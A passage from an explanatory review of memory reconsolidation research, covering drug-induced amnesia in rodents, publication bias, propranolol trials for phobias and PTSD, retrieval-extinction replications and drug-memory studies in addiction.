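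The wider set of Leuven experiments also found essentially no effect of midazolam, with an average of 0.04 standard deviations across 27 comparisons and 324 rats. The 33 comparable published results, from 15 papers, mostly ranged from about 1 to more than 4 standard deviations. Effect sizes varied greatly between research groups. One university department in Córdoba, Argentina, usually found effects of more than 2 standard deviations, while a group in Tokyo found about 0.8.

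A null result is informative only if the drug was active. The best evidence that it was active here is indirect, because it comes from the original laboratory, where the same procedure did cause amnesia. That shows that midazolam can cause amnesia, but not that every injection elsewhere was equally potent.

The Leuven group also tested fear of a tone, which is closer to what Nader's rats had learned. In those experiments, published by Luyten and colleagues in 2021, systemic anisomycin and cycloheximide caused no amnesia. An important difference is that Nader's infusions went directly into the amygdala.

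Propranolol has had mixed results in rodents. Schroyens and colleagues' list of published studies includes both successes and failures at 5 and 10 mg per kilogram in rats that feared a place. Cox, Faliagkas and colleagues (2022), including Kindt, tried to find a form of training that would reliably leave a memory open to disruption, and reported a series of null findings in *Interfering With Contextual Fear Memories by Post-reactivation Administration of Propranolol in Mice*.

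### How many failures stay unpublished?

After so many failures, the Leuven group wondered why the published literature contained so few. Schroyens and colleagues preregistered a search for experiments that tested anisomycin, midazolam, MK-801 or propranolol on fear of a place in rats and mice. To avoid counting experiments that nobody expected to work, two researchers who did not know the outcomes chose only those with standard conditions. The conditions included a memory less than a week old and a reminder less than twice as long as the training session.

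This left 95 comparisons between a drug and a control, from 52 papers. About 80% showed significant amnesia. Only one paper, which tested propranolol, reported an overall failure.

Schroyens and colleagues then asked other researchers for unpublished data. They received 12 comparisons from five research groups, and only about 20% of these showed significant amnesia. They had to leave out more than half of the unpublished data they heard about. Three groups said they had whole series of suitable experiments but did not want to share them.

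The 12 comparisons are too few to estimate how often such experiments fail, and people who answer a request of this kind may have more failures to report than those who do not. The published results also suggest that some failures are missing. Small experiments give less precise estimates, so their results should scatter widely on both sides of the true effect. If researchers don't publish the small experiments that happened to find little, the published ones will mostly show large effects. Schroyens and colleagues found this lopsided pattern, and it remained when they allowed for differences between drugs and research groups.

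A lopsided pattern can also arise without publication bias, because a laboratory that regularly gets large effects may reasonably decide to use fewer rats. The pattern was strongest for midazolam. In separate analyses of each drug, it did not appear for MK-801, and for anisomycin and propranolol it disappeared after accounting for the research group. So the evidence for publication bias is good for this literature as a whole but uneven across the drugs, and it is weaker for anisomycin, which provided the original evidence for reconsolidation.

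### The protein-synthesis experiments taken together

*A meta-analysis of the effect of protein synthesis inhibitors* (Carneiro, Amorim and Amaral, 2023) covers 313 comparisons from 91 papers on fear conditioning in rats and mice, published through 2018. Anisomycin was the drug in 86% of them.

In the reconsolidation experiments, animals given the drug around a reminder later froze less than controls, by 19 percentage points for injections into the body (36 comparisons), 20 for the amygdala (47) and 19 for the hippocampus (20). If untreated rats froze for 60% of the test, treated rats would freeze for about 40%, a substantial reduction that still leaves most of the fear. Giving the drug around the original training reduced later freezing by 14 to 20 points, so the drug affects a recalled memory about as much as a new one.

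Injecting the drug into the body seems to work about as well on average as infusing it into the amygdala, so the difference in route probably doesn't fully explain the Leuven failures with a tone.

Carneiro and colleagues found little sign of publication bias. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Leuven analysis, since Carneiro's group studied different drugs and also included fear of a tone. Their set contained control experiments in which researchers hoped to find no effect, and these could hide a bias towards positive findings in the other experiments. Few papers reported randomising the animals or calculating in advance how many they needed.

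The results varied far more than chance would produce, and most of the boundary conditions explained little of this variation. The length of the reminder mattered, as in Suzuki's mice. The age of the memory had no clear effect, although the few memories more than 20 days old seemed harder to disrupt. Stronger shocks made no detectable difference. Experiments with more shocks found larger drug effects, the opposite of what one would expect if strong memories resist change, but most of that trend came from a few experiments with 60 shocks.

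Carneiro and colleagues also estimated that the average experiment had roughly a two-in-three chance of detecting the average effect. About a third of such experiments should therefore miss the effect even if it is real, so a single null result is only weak evidence against it. This argument does not apply to the Leuven series with midazolam, because those experiments had a much better chance of detecting the effects they were designed to replicate.

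The evidence is therefore best for drugs that directly block protein synthesis, which doctors would not use to treat a phobia, and weaker for propranolol and midazolam, which they can prescribe.

### Phobias

The most striking result with a real fear came from Soeter and Kindt in 2015, who recruited 45 people afraid of spiders. One group faced a tarantula for about two minutes and then took 40 mg of propranolol, another faced the tarantula and then took a placebo, and a third took propranolol without seeing the spider. People who had both the encounter and the drug went from avoiding the tarantula to approaching it, and the change lasted at least a year. The other two groups did not change in this way. The people who could now approach a tarantula still described themselves as afraid of spiders, and their own ratings improved only some months later.

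Each group had only 15 people, and later trials have been less encouraging. The 2022 review by Schroyens and colleagues lists two trials from Kindt's own laboratory among those that found no effect, one on fear of public speaking (Elsey and colleagues, 2020) and one on fear of spiders (Elsey and Kindt, 2021).

The evidence on dental fear is similar. *Perioperative Propranolol Against Dental Anxiety* compares its null result with an earlier trial by Liu and colleagues in 23 people, in which propranolol seemed to reduce anxiety during treatment. That earlier result was significant only with a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction and so reaches significance more easily than the usual two-tailed test.

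### Post-traumatic stress disorder

Patients with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) have older and usually more complicated memories than volunteers who received a few shocks the day before. The reminder is normally the patient's own account of the event, which a therapist may turn into a short script. Researchers then measure the body's response, such as heart rate and sweating, while the patient imagines the event. They measure symptoms separately, with a clinician or the patient rating problems such as nightmares, avoidance and being constantly on guard on a scale.

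| Trial | Patients | Comparison | Main result | Last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brunet and colleagues, 2008 | 19 | Placebo | Weaker bodily response, no clear change in symptoms | One week |
| Wood and colleagues, 2015 | 18 | Propranolol without the reminder | No difference in bodily response or symptoms | One week |
| Brunet and colleagues, 2018 | 60 | Placebo | Fewer symptoms with propranolol | After six weekly sessions |
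| Nepal trial, 2013–14 | 46 | Paroxetine, an antidepressant | Both groups improved | 26 weeks |

Alain Brunet and colleagues ran the first of these trials. *Pharmacological enhancement of exposure-based treatment in PTSD* describes 19 patients who had a single session about their trauma, after which nine took propranolol, in one fast-acting and one slow-acting dose, and ten took a placebo. A week later, according to *Verbal manipulations of learning expectancy do not enhance reconsolidation*, the propranolol group had a lower heart rate and sweated less while imagining the event. Their PTSD symptoms did not differ significantly from those of the placebo group. A weaker bodily response in the laboratory does not show that a patient has recovered, because nightmares and avoidance might continue.

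In 2015 Wood and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, reported three experiments that did not reproduce even the bodily effect. Only the first used propranolol. Ten patients took it with a reminder and eight without, and a week later the groups did not differ in bodily response or symptoms. The other two tested mifepristone, which blocks receptors for the stress hormone cortisol, and also found no effect.

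Brunet and colleagues then moved from one session to six weekly ones. Early trials in France, Canada and the United States reported that symptoms fell and were still lower six months later, but none of these trials had a placebo group. One compared treated patients with patients who had refused the treatment, and the two groups may have differed in many other ways.

Their 2018 trial was a much better test. Sixty patients took propranolol or a placebo 90 minutes before each of six short sessions in which they went over the traumatic event. Symptoms fell in both groups, but they fell further with propranolol. This is the best evidence that the treatment helps patients, though it is weaker evidence of how it works. Because the patients took the drug before recalling the event, it might have helped by keeping them calmer during the sessions. No group took propranolol without the sessions, so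 the trial could not show that the reminder was necessary.

In 2021 Roullet and colleagues compared the same kind of sessions with and without propranolol, with mixed results according to the Leuven review. In several trials, both the drug and placebo groups improved, according to the dental trial's report. Repeatedly talking through a trauma resembles exposure therapy, which works for many patients without any drug, so propranolol has to add to the benefit of an already useful treatment.

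*Systematic review and meta-analysis of propranolol*, published in 2025, also covers the trial in Nepal, which compared six weeks of propranolol with reminder sessions against 26 weeks of daily paroxetine. Forty patients finished the first six weeks, and 34 completed the study as planned. Both groups improved by the seventh week, and at 26 weeks nobody's symptom score was above the cutoff for PTSD. A short treatment that works as well as half a year of tablets would be valuable where therapists are scarce. But the trial had no placebo group, so we can't tell how much either group would have improved anyway.

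The most recent study from Kindt's side, *A brief treatment for veterans with PTSD*, is even smaller. It reports on seven veterans who had a brief reconsolidation treatment while waiting for ordinary trauma therapy, and it again had no control group.

In July 2026, Sierra and colleagues still described the results in PTSD as mixed. They think this is because a fear memory depends on a network of many brain regions, so if a drug disrupts one part, the rest can compensate. This might explain why an old trauma is harder to weaken than a laboratory fear. It fits the other failures less well, because a swallowed pill reaches the whole brain and propranolol has also failed to weaken healthy volunteers' day-old fear of a picture.

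### Was the memory ever destabilised?

Defenders of reconsolidation can answer all these failures with the familiar reply that the reminder did not destabilise the memory. Bos and colleagues said this about their own experiment, inferring that they "did not trigger reconsolidation" from the fact that fear had not fallen a day later. They acknowledged that this was an after-the-fact explanation and asked for a measure of destabilisation that does not depend on the outcome.

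Kindt's laboratory had proposed using a change in how strongly the volunteer expects a shock as a sign that the memory has destabilised. This measure is informative only if the volunteer has fully learned the rule linking the picture to the shock. Bos and colleagues think that when a shock follows the picture only some of the time, a memory can destabilise without any shift in expectation. The measure is therefore least useful in the 2009 procedure that gave the original result. In the later Amsterdam replication, students whose expectations did fall were no less afraid than the rest.

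The reply also creates a statistical problem. If nobody knows in advance which reminder will work, a laboratory may try several and report the one that did. Suppose propranolol has no effect and a researcher tests five reminders, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one appears to work is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. In the 2022 review, Schroyens and colleagues describe the search for the right reminder as trial and error and ask for large replications across several laboratories.

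In a fair test in people, several laboratories would predict which reminders should and should not destabilise the memory, then give propranolol or a placebo after each. They would need to check that the placebo group still showed fear specific to the learned cue on the last day, and that propranolol had lowered blood pressure more than the placebo had. If propranolol reduced fear only after the reminders predicted to destabilise the memory, the result would support the defenders' reply. If it reduced fear after none of them, defenders would have to give up their account of when memories destabilise, though they could keep the wider theory.

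Rats allow a more direct test, because experimenters can examine the synapses. An experimenter could check some rats soon after the reminder for the AMPA receptor exchange and protein breakdown that go with destabilisation, and give the others the drug. The Leuven procedure would suit this test especially well, because it caused amnesia in one combination of experimenter and laboratory and not in the others. If failed destabilisation explains the difference, the synaptic changes should appear only in rats from the combination that produced amnesia. If the changes appear in every combination and the drug is shown to be active, then the memories in the other combinations were open to change and the drug still did not weaken them.

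## Can extinction training timed after retrieval do the same without a drug?

Experimenters give propranolol or anisomycin to keep a destabilised memory from settling again. Retrieval-extinction uses the same few hours to try to change the memory. The experimenter gives one reminder, waits, and then runs ordinary extinction, hoping that learning that no shock follows will update the original memory. The review *Neurochemical and molecular mechanisms underlying the retrieval-extinction effect* describes the intended change as one from "CS-fear" to "CS-no-fear". In the tone example, retrieval-extinction should lower the acquisition weight of 0.89, which ordinary extinction leaves unchanged, so fear should stay low in the return tests.

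This would be convenient for therapists, who would only need to add a short reminder and a pause to the start of each exposure therapy session.

A reminder is a tone without a shock, just like every extinction trial. Experimenters usually give the comparison group the same total number of tones, so the two groups differ only in the pause after the first tone. A theory of retrieval-extinction has to explain why a ten-minute pause at that point would determine whether an animal edits an old memory or stores a new one beside it.

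### The first results in rats and people

Marie Monfils, LeDoux and colleagues published the first test in 2009. Rats learned to fear a tone and heard it once more a day later. Extinction began 10 minutes, one hour or six hours after that reminder. According to *Advances in fear memory erasure and its neural mechanisms*, fear did not return in tests of spontaneous recovery, reinstatement or renewal if extinction began 10 minutes to an hour after the reminder. Fear returned as usual in rats that had extinction outside the period when the memory was vulnerable.

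Monfils and colleagues also looked for signs that the synapses had been destabilised. A second tone one hour after the first removed a phosphate group from GluR1, a component of AMPA receptors, which suggests that the synapses could now change. A second tone only three minutes after the first, as in ordinary extinction, did not have this effect, so the pause may help make the synapses changeable.

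A human version followed within months, in Schiller, Monfils and colleagues' *Preventing the return of fear in humans using reconsolidation update mechanisms* (2010). They showed volunteers two coloured squares and gave a mild shock to the wrist on 38% of the showings of one of them. They measured fear by how much more the volunteers sweated, recorded as skin conductance, in response to that square than to the safe one. The next day, one group of 20 saw the feared square once, 10 minutes before extinction. A second group of 23 saw it six hours before extinction, when the memory should have settled again. The remaining 22 had extinction without a separate reminder.

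All three groups had stopped responding more to the feared square by the end of extinction. A day later, the response came back in the six-hour and no-reminder groups but not in the 10-minute group. The six-hour group had also seen the reminder, so the reminder alone could not explain the difference.

About a year later, 19 of the 65 volunteers returned for a reinstatement test with four unsignalled shocks. Fear returned in the 11 people from the two comparison groups but not in the eight from the 10-minute group. With so few people the statistics were weak, and the difference in how the groups changed fell just short of significance, even on a one-tailed test.

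A further experiment with 18 volunteers tested whether the effect was specific to the reminded cue. Two squares predicted the shock, and the volunteers saw only one of them before extinction. After unsignalled shocks the next day, fear of the other square returned, but fear of the reminded one did not. This resembles Doyère and colleagues' selective result with a drug in rats, and it made the reconsolidation explanation look much more convincing.

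### Other laboratories try it

Roughly half of the early attempts to repeat these results succeeded. Oyarzún, Lopez-Barroso and colleagues (2012), in *Updating Fearful Memories with Extinction Training during Reconsolidation*, used unpleasant sounds instead of shocks and paired each of two cues with its own sound, so that one sound would not call up both memories. In 17 people, fear returned less to the cue they had been reminded of than to the other (p = 0.004). The rise in fear of the other cue after extinction was only marginally significant (p = 0.055).

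Kindt and Soeter had by then failed twice to find the effect with pictures of spiders. Oyarzún and colleagues offered several reasons. People lose a fear of spiders slowly, the shock had followed the picture on 75% or 100% of showings, and the loud bursts of noise used to measure startle may themselves have frightened the volunteers. Kindt and Soeter had also asked the volunteers to rate their expectations throughout, which might have strengthened the volunteers' conscious knowledge of the rule.

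*Are fear memories erasable?* (Golkar, Bellander and colleagues, 2012) tested the first of these reasons, the choice of frightening pictures. In one experiment, 19 people learned to fear two photographs of frightened faces, and in another, 20 people learned to fear cues with no natural link to danger. The fear returned in both experiments despite a single reminder 10 minutes before extinction, so the choice of pictures is unlikely to explain the failures. The startle result for the faces did not change when the analysis left out six people who had not clearly learned or extinguished the fear. However, both experiments used noise bursts to measure startle, so the objection to noise bursts still applies.

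Results in rats were similarly mixed, with several groups reporting success and several reporting failure, and the procedures differed in many ways. In 2017 Laura Luyten and Beckers therefore repeated three of the original experiments by Monfils and colleagues as exactly as they could, with a preregistered plan. Rats given the reminder before extinction showed as much return of fear as rats given ordinary extinction, whether they were tested after a delay, after unsignalled shocks or in a new place.

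Gershman and colleagues tried to identify which failures their latent-cause model could explain. The model includes the age of the memory, but it has no counterpart for many other differences between experiments, such as the pitch of a tone or the emotional quality of a picture. When Costanzi and colleagues gave mice the reminder 29 days after training instead of one, retrieval-extinction worked no better than ordinary extinction. The model predicts this failure because, after a month, the mice should attribute the extinction trials to a new cause. But Luyten and Beckers kept the original timing, so the age of the memory cannot explain their result.

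### The registered replication

By 2016 nobody had closely repeated the 2010 human experiment with a large sample. Chalkia, Schroyens and colleagues (2020) set out to do so in *No persistent attenuation of fear memories in humans*. The study was a registered report, a format in which a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data and agrees to publish the result whatever it is.

They kept the groups with and without a reminder, and dropped the six-hour group because the theory predicts it would do no better than ordinary extinction. Published studies suggested a benefit of about 0.53 standard deviations, so they planned for 62 people in each group, enough for a 90% chance of detecting an effect that size. The effect in the original experiment was larger, at 0.73.

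The main test, fixed in advance in the plan, compared the two groups' recovery scores. Each person's score was the extra response to the feared square on the first trial of day three minus the extra response on the last extinction trial of day two.

Of 246 people tested, 124 remained after exclusions, 62 per group. Most of those excluded (82 people) had not learned to fear the square clearly enough, which is unsurprising because the shock followed it on only 37.5% of showings. Fear came back in both groups. The recovery score was 0.21 in the reminder group and 0.16 in the other, a small difference opposite to the predicted direction (d = 0.17, p = 0.35). After four unsignalled shocks later that day, the scores were 0.22 and 0.21 (d = 0.02). Processing the skin-conductance data a different way gave the same result.

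A rough 95% interval, estimated from the group sizes, puts the effect on spontaneous recovery between a benefit of about 0.18 standard deviations and a harm of about 0.52. The experiment is therefore compatible with a very small benefit, but not with one as large as that reported in 2010. The reinstatement result needs a little more caution, because this test came on the same day as a further round of extinction rather than a year later.

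### The people left out in 2010

The 2010 paper reported excluding six people, or about 8%, for failing to learn or extinguish the fear. Within a month of starting, the Leuven group found that the same published rule would have excluded about three-quarters of the first 35 people it tested.

The researchers stopped testing and asked for the original data. *The three R's of scientific integrity* (McIntosh and Chambers, 2020), an editorial in the journal that had accepted the plan, reports that the six exclusions covered only people who had completed all three days. The original team had dropped about half of everyone who enrolled, based on what Schiller called "a judgment call after day 1 or 2 data became available". A 2018 correction put the true number of participants in the main experiment at 126. In the experiment with two feared squares, the team had excluded 52 of 70.

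Schiller and Phelps, the first and last authors, then tried to write down rules that matched their decisions. Their best list had 11 conditions and fitted 93% of cases. With the journal's agreement, the Leuven group used this list in its replication as the closest available approximation of the original selection.

In a verification report, Chalkia, Van Oudenhove and Beckers (2020) ran seven sets of analyses on the data from the 2010 paper to find out how much the selection of participants had mattered. With the exclusions the original team had made, they could mostly reproduce the published results for the main experiment. With any consistent exclusion rule, or with everybody included, fear returned to a very similar degree with and without the reminder. They could not test the effect of exclusions in the two-square experiment because data from some of the excluded people were missing, but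 even in the original sample of 18 they failed to confirm the reported difference.

Such choices could create an effect without anyone intending it. The recovery score subtracts the response at the end of day two, so dropping people because of how they responded that day directly changes one of the score's two terms, even if the team made every decision before the test on day three. Nobody has shown that this happened, only that the group difference depended on who stayed in the analysis.

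McIntosh and Chambers concluded that the 2010 study should no longer count as evidence for the effect, but stressed that its problems do not reflect on the quality of other studies. They also learned during peer review that other researchers had abandoned similar experiments, and never published them, because they had to exclude so many people.

One possible defence is that the method works only in people who learn well from occasional shocks, the kind of people the exclusions would have kept. But the replication should have detected such an effect, since it used the same schedule of shocks and nearly the same exclusion rules. *Impact of a reminder/extinction procedure on threat-conditioned pupil size and skin conductance* measured fear by pupil size as well as sweating, and found no benefit in an analysis of all participants. Applying the exclusion rules from the 2018 correction left 53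 people in the pupil analysis, and there was still no difference between reminded and unreminded cues.

### Why a meta-analysis can say something else

In 2016 Alexandra Kredlow, Leslie Unger and Michael Otto pooled the published experiments on retrieval-extinction. They found a small-to-moderate benefit for fear in people, but no statistically significant benefit for fear in animals. For memories of food and drugs, they found a large benefit in animals and too few human studies to judge. The human fear result seems to contradict the registered replication, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears.

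The pool contained only eight human fear experiments, and only three of those tested spontaneous recovery. Chalkia and colleagues point out that, of the three, only the 2010 experiment found that the reminder prevented recovery. The replication then removed most of the reason to trust that result. A pooled average cannot correct for undisclosed exclusions, because the analysts see only the figures each team reported.

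The result of one of the other two studies depends heavily on the choice of score. Shira Meir Drexler and colleagues reported in 2014 that fear recovered with and without the reminder, but the meta-analysis entered their study as a moderate benefit of 0.59. The two groups responded about equally at the test, but they had ended extinction at slightly different levels, and the meta-analysis measured the change from the end of extinction to the test.

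For example, suppose both groups show an extra response of 0.20 at the test. If the group without a reminder ended extinction at 0 and the reminder group ended it at 0.10, their recovery scores are 0.20 and 0.10. The reminder appears to have halved the recovery, yet both groups are equally afraid. Anderson and colleagues found inconsistent indices of this kind, among other problems, across the field in their 2026 review of spontaneous recovery.

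Kredlow, Unger and Otto also noticed that smaller experiments tended to report larger effects, though their formal correction for publication bias made no adjustment. A registered report avoids several of these problems, because the researchers choose the sample size and the score before they see any data, and the journal cannot reject the paper for a null result. But the registered report is still one experiment with students and coloured squares. The meta-analysis covers more kinds of people and procedures, and an updated version that replaced the 2010 result with the newer experiments would be more informative than either the registered report or the existing meta-analysis.

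Trials with anxious people have been mostly disappointing. Chalkia and colleagues list three, published between 2015 and 2018, in which people with phobias or high anxiety gained nothing extra from the reminder. An experiment by Michael Telch and colleagues in 2017 did find a benefit. Individual differences may be part of the explanation. In 2018, Jason Shumake, Monfils and colleagues re-analysed older data from 215 rodents, sorting the animals into seven types by how they had learned and extinguished fear. Only two types, a third of the animals, showed a lasting reduction in fear. That result suggests a reasonable hypothesis for new experiments, but it is weak evidence, since sorting animals after the fact will usually turn up some group that did well.

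### Does a benefit have to come from reconsolidation?

Some experiments find that less fear returns when extinction training follows a reminder and a pause. Even if the effect is fragile, these results need an explanation. One possibility is that the procedure rewrites the old memory. Another is that it spaces out the extinction trials, which can affect how well an animal retains what it learns.

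If the reminder works by destabilising the memory, it has to come before extinction. But in 2013 Baker, McNally and Richardson found that a reminder given after extinction also reduced the return of fear in adolescent rats. McNally and colleagues reported a similar result for alcohol seeking that year. The new learning in these experiments had finished before the reminder, so it can't have been written into a memory that the reminder destabilised.

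*The role of prediction error and memory destabilization in extinction of cued-fear* describes a more direct test in rats. Before the reminder, the experimenters infused the amygdala with a drug that blocks a type of dopamine receptor and should prevent destabilisation. The reminder still helped, and it also helped when it ended in the expected shock and so produced no prediction error. Returning the rats to the training box before extinction had no such effect, so the cue was necessary. The experimenters suggest that the reminder helps animals to consolidate the extinction memory. If they are right, the acquisition weight stays at 0.89, and the reminder improves the extinction weight that opposes it.

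The timing of the benefit is also odd. *Retrieval and Reconsolidation Accounts of Fear Extinction*, a 2016 study, tested rats 3.25 hours after extinction. Rats that had received ordinary extinction were still calm, but rats that had received the reminder first showed no sign of having been through extinction, so the reminder had not erased their fear by then.

Gershman and colleagues can explain the pause without a special biological state. Their fuller model assumes that an animal keeps revising its explanation of a trial during the quiet time afterward. During the pause after the reminder, the animal lowers the old weight a little, so the tones that come next clash less with what the old cause predicts. The animal is then more likely to attribute them to that cause, and extinction continues to lower the old weight. A very long pause removes this benefit by making a new cause more likely.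 The account is coherent, but it depends on that assumption, and it predicts a benefit in experiments such as those of Luyten and Beckers, which found none.

### A short-lived effect and a longer one

The most substantial recent experiments are in *Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales* (2025), where Ni, Wang and colleagues examined what happens soon after retrieval-extinction, when the memory should not yet have restabilised. Schiller is a co-author, so this is not an independent replication.

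In the first study, 57 volunteers learned to fear one cue, and 30 of them received a reminder 10 minutes before extinction. Half an hour after extinction, fear returned only in the group that received no reminder. The difference between the groups was barely significant (p = 0.048).

In the second study, 79 volunteers learned to fear two cues and were reminded of one. The experimenters later gave them unsignalled shocks and tested separate groups at three different times.

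| Time of test after extinction | People | Reminded cue | Unreminded cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 27 | Fear did not return | Fear did not return |
| 6 hours | 26 | Fear returned | Fear returned |
| 24 hours | 26 | Fear did not return | Fear returned |

Ni and colleagues interpret this as two separate processes. One acts at once, covers both cues and fades within hours. The other appears by the next day and affects only the reminded cue, as reconsolidation predicts. They suggest that the quick effect resembles deliberately suppressing unwanted memories. People who rated themselves better at controlling their thoughts showed less return of fear at 30 minutes, but not at the later times.

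The third study, with 75 volunteers, tested whether the quick effect depends on the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area important for cognitive control. The experimenters applied magnetic pulses either to this area, to disrupt it, or to the top of the head, as a comparison. Fear stayed low only in volunteers who had received a reminder and whose prefrontal cortex had not been disrupted.

eLife, which published the work, also published the reviewers' comments on *Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms*, and these are sceptical about much of the interpretation. The fear score subtracts the response to the safe cue, and in the 30-minute group of the second study that response was unusually high at the test. A reviewer noted that without this, the 30-minute and 6-hour groups would look much the same. The second study also had no group without a reminder, so the low fear of the unreminded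 cue at 30 minutes might mean that the reminder had done nothing in particular. Exclusions were again uneven. All eight people dropped after day one of the first study came from the no-reminder group, and 19 of the 37 dropped after day two of the second study came from the 30-minute group. The six-hour group also took its test at a different time of day from the other two.

These objections mostly concern the quick effect. The 24-hour result is stronger because it compares two cues in the same people. Subtracting the same safe-cue response from both does not change the difference between them, so an odd response to the safe cue cannot have produced it. Ni and colleagues also report that their results for the first two studies held when they added back the people they had excluded for failing to learn, although one reviewer found those analyses inconsistent with the main ones. But the 24-hour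 group had only 26 people, and some other experiments with the same design have found the effect while others have not.

| Experiment with one reminded and one unreminded cue | People analysed | Less return of fear to the reminded cue? |
|---|---|---|
| Schiller and colleagues, 2010 | 18 | Yes, but the re-analysis did not confirm it |
| Oyarzún and colleagues, 2012 | 17 | Yes |
| Golkar and colleagues, 2012, faces | 19 | No |
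| Golkar and colleagues, 2012, neutral cues | 20 | No |
| Pupil-size study, with exclusions | 53 | No |
| Ni and colleagues, 2025, 24-hour group | 26 | Yes |

The obvious next step would be a registered replication of the 24-hour comparison, run without Schiller's involvement and with exclusion rules fixed beforehand. It would need far more than 26 people, but only one group.

### Rewriting memories that involve no fear

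If new learning after a reminder can rewrite a memory, it should also work on memories that don't involve fear. In the best-known example, from 2003, Matthew Walker and colleagues taught people to tap a sequence of keys. A day later, some of them briefly rehearsed the sequence and then learned a second one. On the third day, this group had become less accurate at the first sequence, as if learning the second had disturbed the memory while it was unstable.

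Hardwicke, Taqi and Shanks tried to repeat this in 2016. In four close replications with 64 people, rehearsing the old sequence before learning a new one did not impair memory of the old one. They then ran three experiments with 48 people who had to recall sequences resembling telephone numbers or passwords. Recalling the old sequence before learning the new one seemed to help people remember the old one.

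*Modification of episodic memories by novel learning* reports another negative result, this one for memory of pictures. Ninety-six students learned one set of pictures and, a week later, received a reminder of it, a new set to learn, both, or neither. Receiving both did not reproduce the change in memory that an earlier experiment had found. These tasks involve different brain systems from conditioned fear, so the results cannot show that fear is equally resistant to change. But they weaken the broader claim that recalling something routinely opens it to being overwritten by whatever a person learns next.

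## Can learned craving and reward-seeking be weakened this way?

Exposure therapy helps many people with phobias. In the equivalent for addiction, patients repeatedly look at or handle things that remind them of the drug, without taking it. Milton (2023), in *Drug memory reconsolidation*, cites meta-analyses that found this had little or no effect on treatment outcomes. As with fear, extinction leaves the original learning in place. Drug cues are also unusually hard to extinguish, because a cue that has often come with a drug can itself become rewarding. A way of changing the original memory would therefore be even more useful for addiction than for phobias.

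### The memories behind drug-seeking

Suppose a rat presses a lever for cocaine, and a light comes on with each dose. The rat learns several things about the light and the lever, and experimenters can test each one separately.

The light becomes a reward in itself, an effect called conditioned reinforcement, so the rat will learn to press a new lever that only switches on the light. The light may also attract the rat, which approaches it as sign-trackers approach a lever that predicts food. When the light appears, the rat works harder at actions it learned separately, which is called Pavlovian-instrumental transfer. Similarly, a smoker might enjoy holding a lighter, cross the room to reach one, and be more willing to walk to the shop for cigarettes when she sees one.

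The rat has also learned to press. At first it presses because it expects cocaine, but with long training the pressing can become a habit that the surroundings trigger.

Outside the laboratory these memories act together, and each can contribute to relapse. A treatment that weakened only one might leave the rat seeking cocaine as hard as before.

### What a reminder opens to change

In 2005 Jonathan Lee, Barry Everitt and colleagues tested whether a drug cue could lose its value as a reward. They briefly reminded rats of a cue that had predicted cocaine, then immediately infused anisomycin into the basolateral amygdala. These rats were later worse at learning to press a new lever that produced the cue. The lever had never delivered cocaine, so the result suggests that the cue itself had lost some of its value. Reminder-dependent amnesia therefore seemed to involve the basolateral amygdala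 for drug cues, as it does for fear.

Later experiments compared two kinds of drug that are less toxic than anisomycin.

| What the cue does | NMDA-receptor blocker with a reminder | Propranolol with a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Acts as a reward in itself | Weakened for cocaine and sucrose | Weakened for cocaine, sucrose and alcohol |
| Attracts the rat | Weakened for sucrose and alcohol | No effect for sucrose or alcohol |
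| Makes the rat work harder at other actions | Weakened for sucrose and alcohol | No effect for sucrose or alcohol |

NMDA-receptor blockers such as MK-801 have a broader effect than propranolol. In tests of whether rats resume drug-seeking, MK-801 reduced cocaine-seeking, while propranolol with a cue as the reminder did not. Propranolol has done better against heroin-seeking, and against alcohol-seeking when experimenters repeated the treatment. Contrary to the table, Cogan and colleagues found that propranolol did reduce sign-trackers' approach to a food cue, so the drug's effect on approach may depend on the procedure.

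Results also conflict for goal-trackers, animals that respond to a cue by going to the food site. Blaiss and Janak failed to weaken this response with a protein-synthesis blocker given after the reminder, while Reichelt and Lee succeeded with MK-801 given before it. Either the drug or its timing could explain the difference. In their review, *Memory reconsolidation in aversive and appetitive settings*, Reichelt and Lee suggest that the memory behind this response may resist protein-synthesis blockers, or that only particular kinds of training and reminder destabilise it.

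Giving MK-801 before the reminder is a further problem, because the drug might have changed what the rats noticed during the reminder as well as what happened to the memory afterwards. Milton cites later work in which these memories did become changeable under specific conditions, and this depended on dopamine signals from the midbrain. The memory can probably change, but only after a rather narrow range of reminders. Giving both drugs after the same reminder to rats with the same training would show which difference mattered.

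Learned actions have been harder to change than cue memories. In an early experiment, a protein-synthesis blocker did not impair a well-learned response after retrieval. In several studies, MK-801 weakened what rats had learned about a cue but did not weaken the learned action.

Exton-McGuinness, Lee and colleagues then took rats that had earned cocaine for a fixed number of lever presses and made that number unpredictable during the reminder session. With this change, MK-801 reduced the rats' later pressing. A reminder session with no reward did not make the memory vulnerable. These results fit the idea that a reminder must contain some surprise, but not too much. However, other teams that trained rats with sucrose or nicotine found that an unrewarded session was enough, so the right kind of reminder for a learned action is still uncertain.

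### Rats that have taken drugs for a long time

Much of the animal evidence comes from conditioned place preference. Experimenters inject a rat with a drug in one chamber and with a drug-free solution in another, then measure how much time it chooses to spend in each. The test is quick, but most of these rats have had only a few doses.

In a 2011 experiment by Robinson and colleagues, propranolol or midazolam given after a reminder reduced rats' preference for a chamber paired with morphine, if the rats had no earlier exposure to the drug. Neither drug worked in rats with a history of chronic morphine, even ten days after the morphine stopped. Other teams have needed several rounds of reminder and propranolol to weaken a preference for cocaine. Since every patient with an addiction has a long drug history, the failure in morphine-experienced rats is probably more relevant to treatment than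 the successes in drug-naive rats.

The latest candidate is baclofen, a muscle relaxant that activates inhibitory receptors in the brain. *GABAB receptor modulation during drug-memory reconsolidation* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found only two experiments that directly tested it after a reminder. In both, experimenters infused it into the brains of male mice that preferred a chamber they associated with morphine. The preference fell and did not return after another dose of morphine. Only one experiment included a control group that received baclofen six hours late, and the two teams shared some members. Trials of baclofen in people with addictions have had mixed results, but none has timed the drug to follow a reminder.

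### Using the drug itself as the reminder

A treatment that works on one cue at a time would be tedious for a smoker, who may associate cigarettes with coffee, the car, certain friends and the end of every meal. All these cues predict the drug, so the drug itself might bring back the memories of all of them together.

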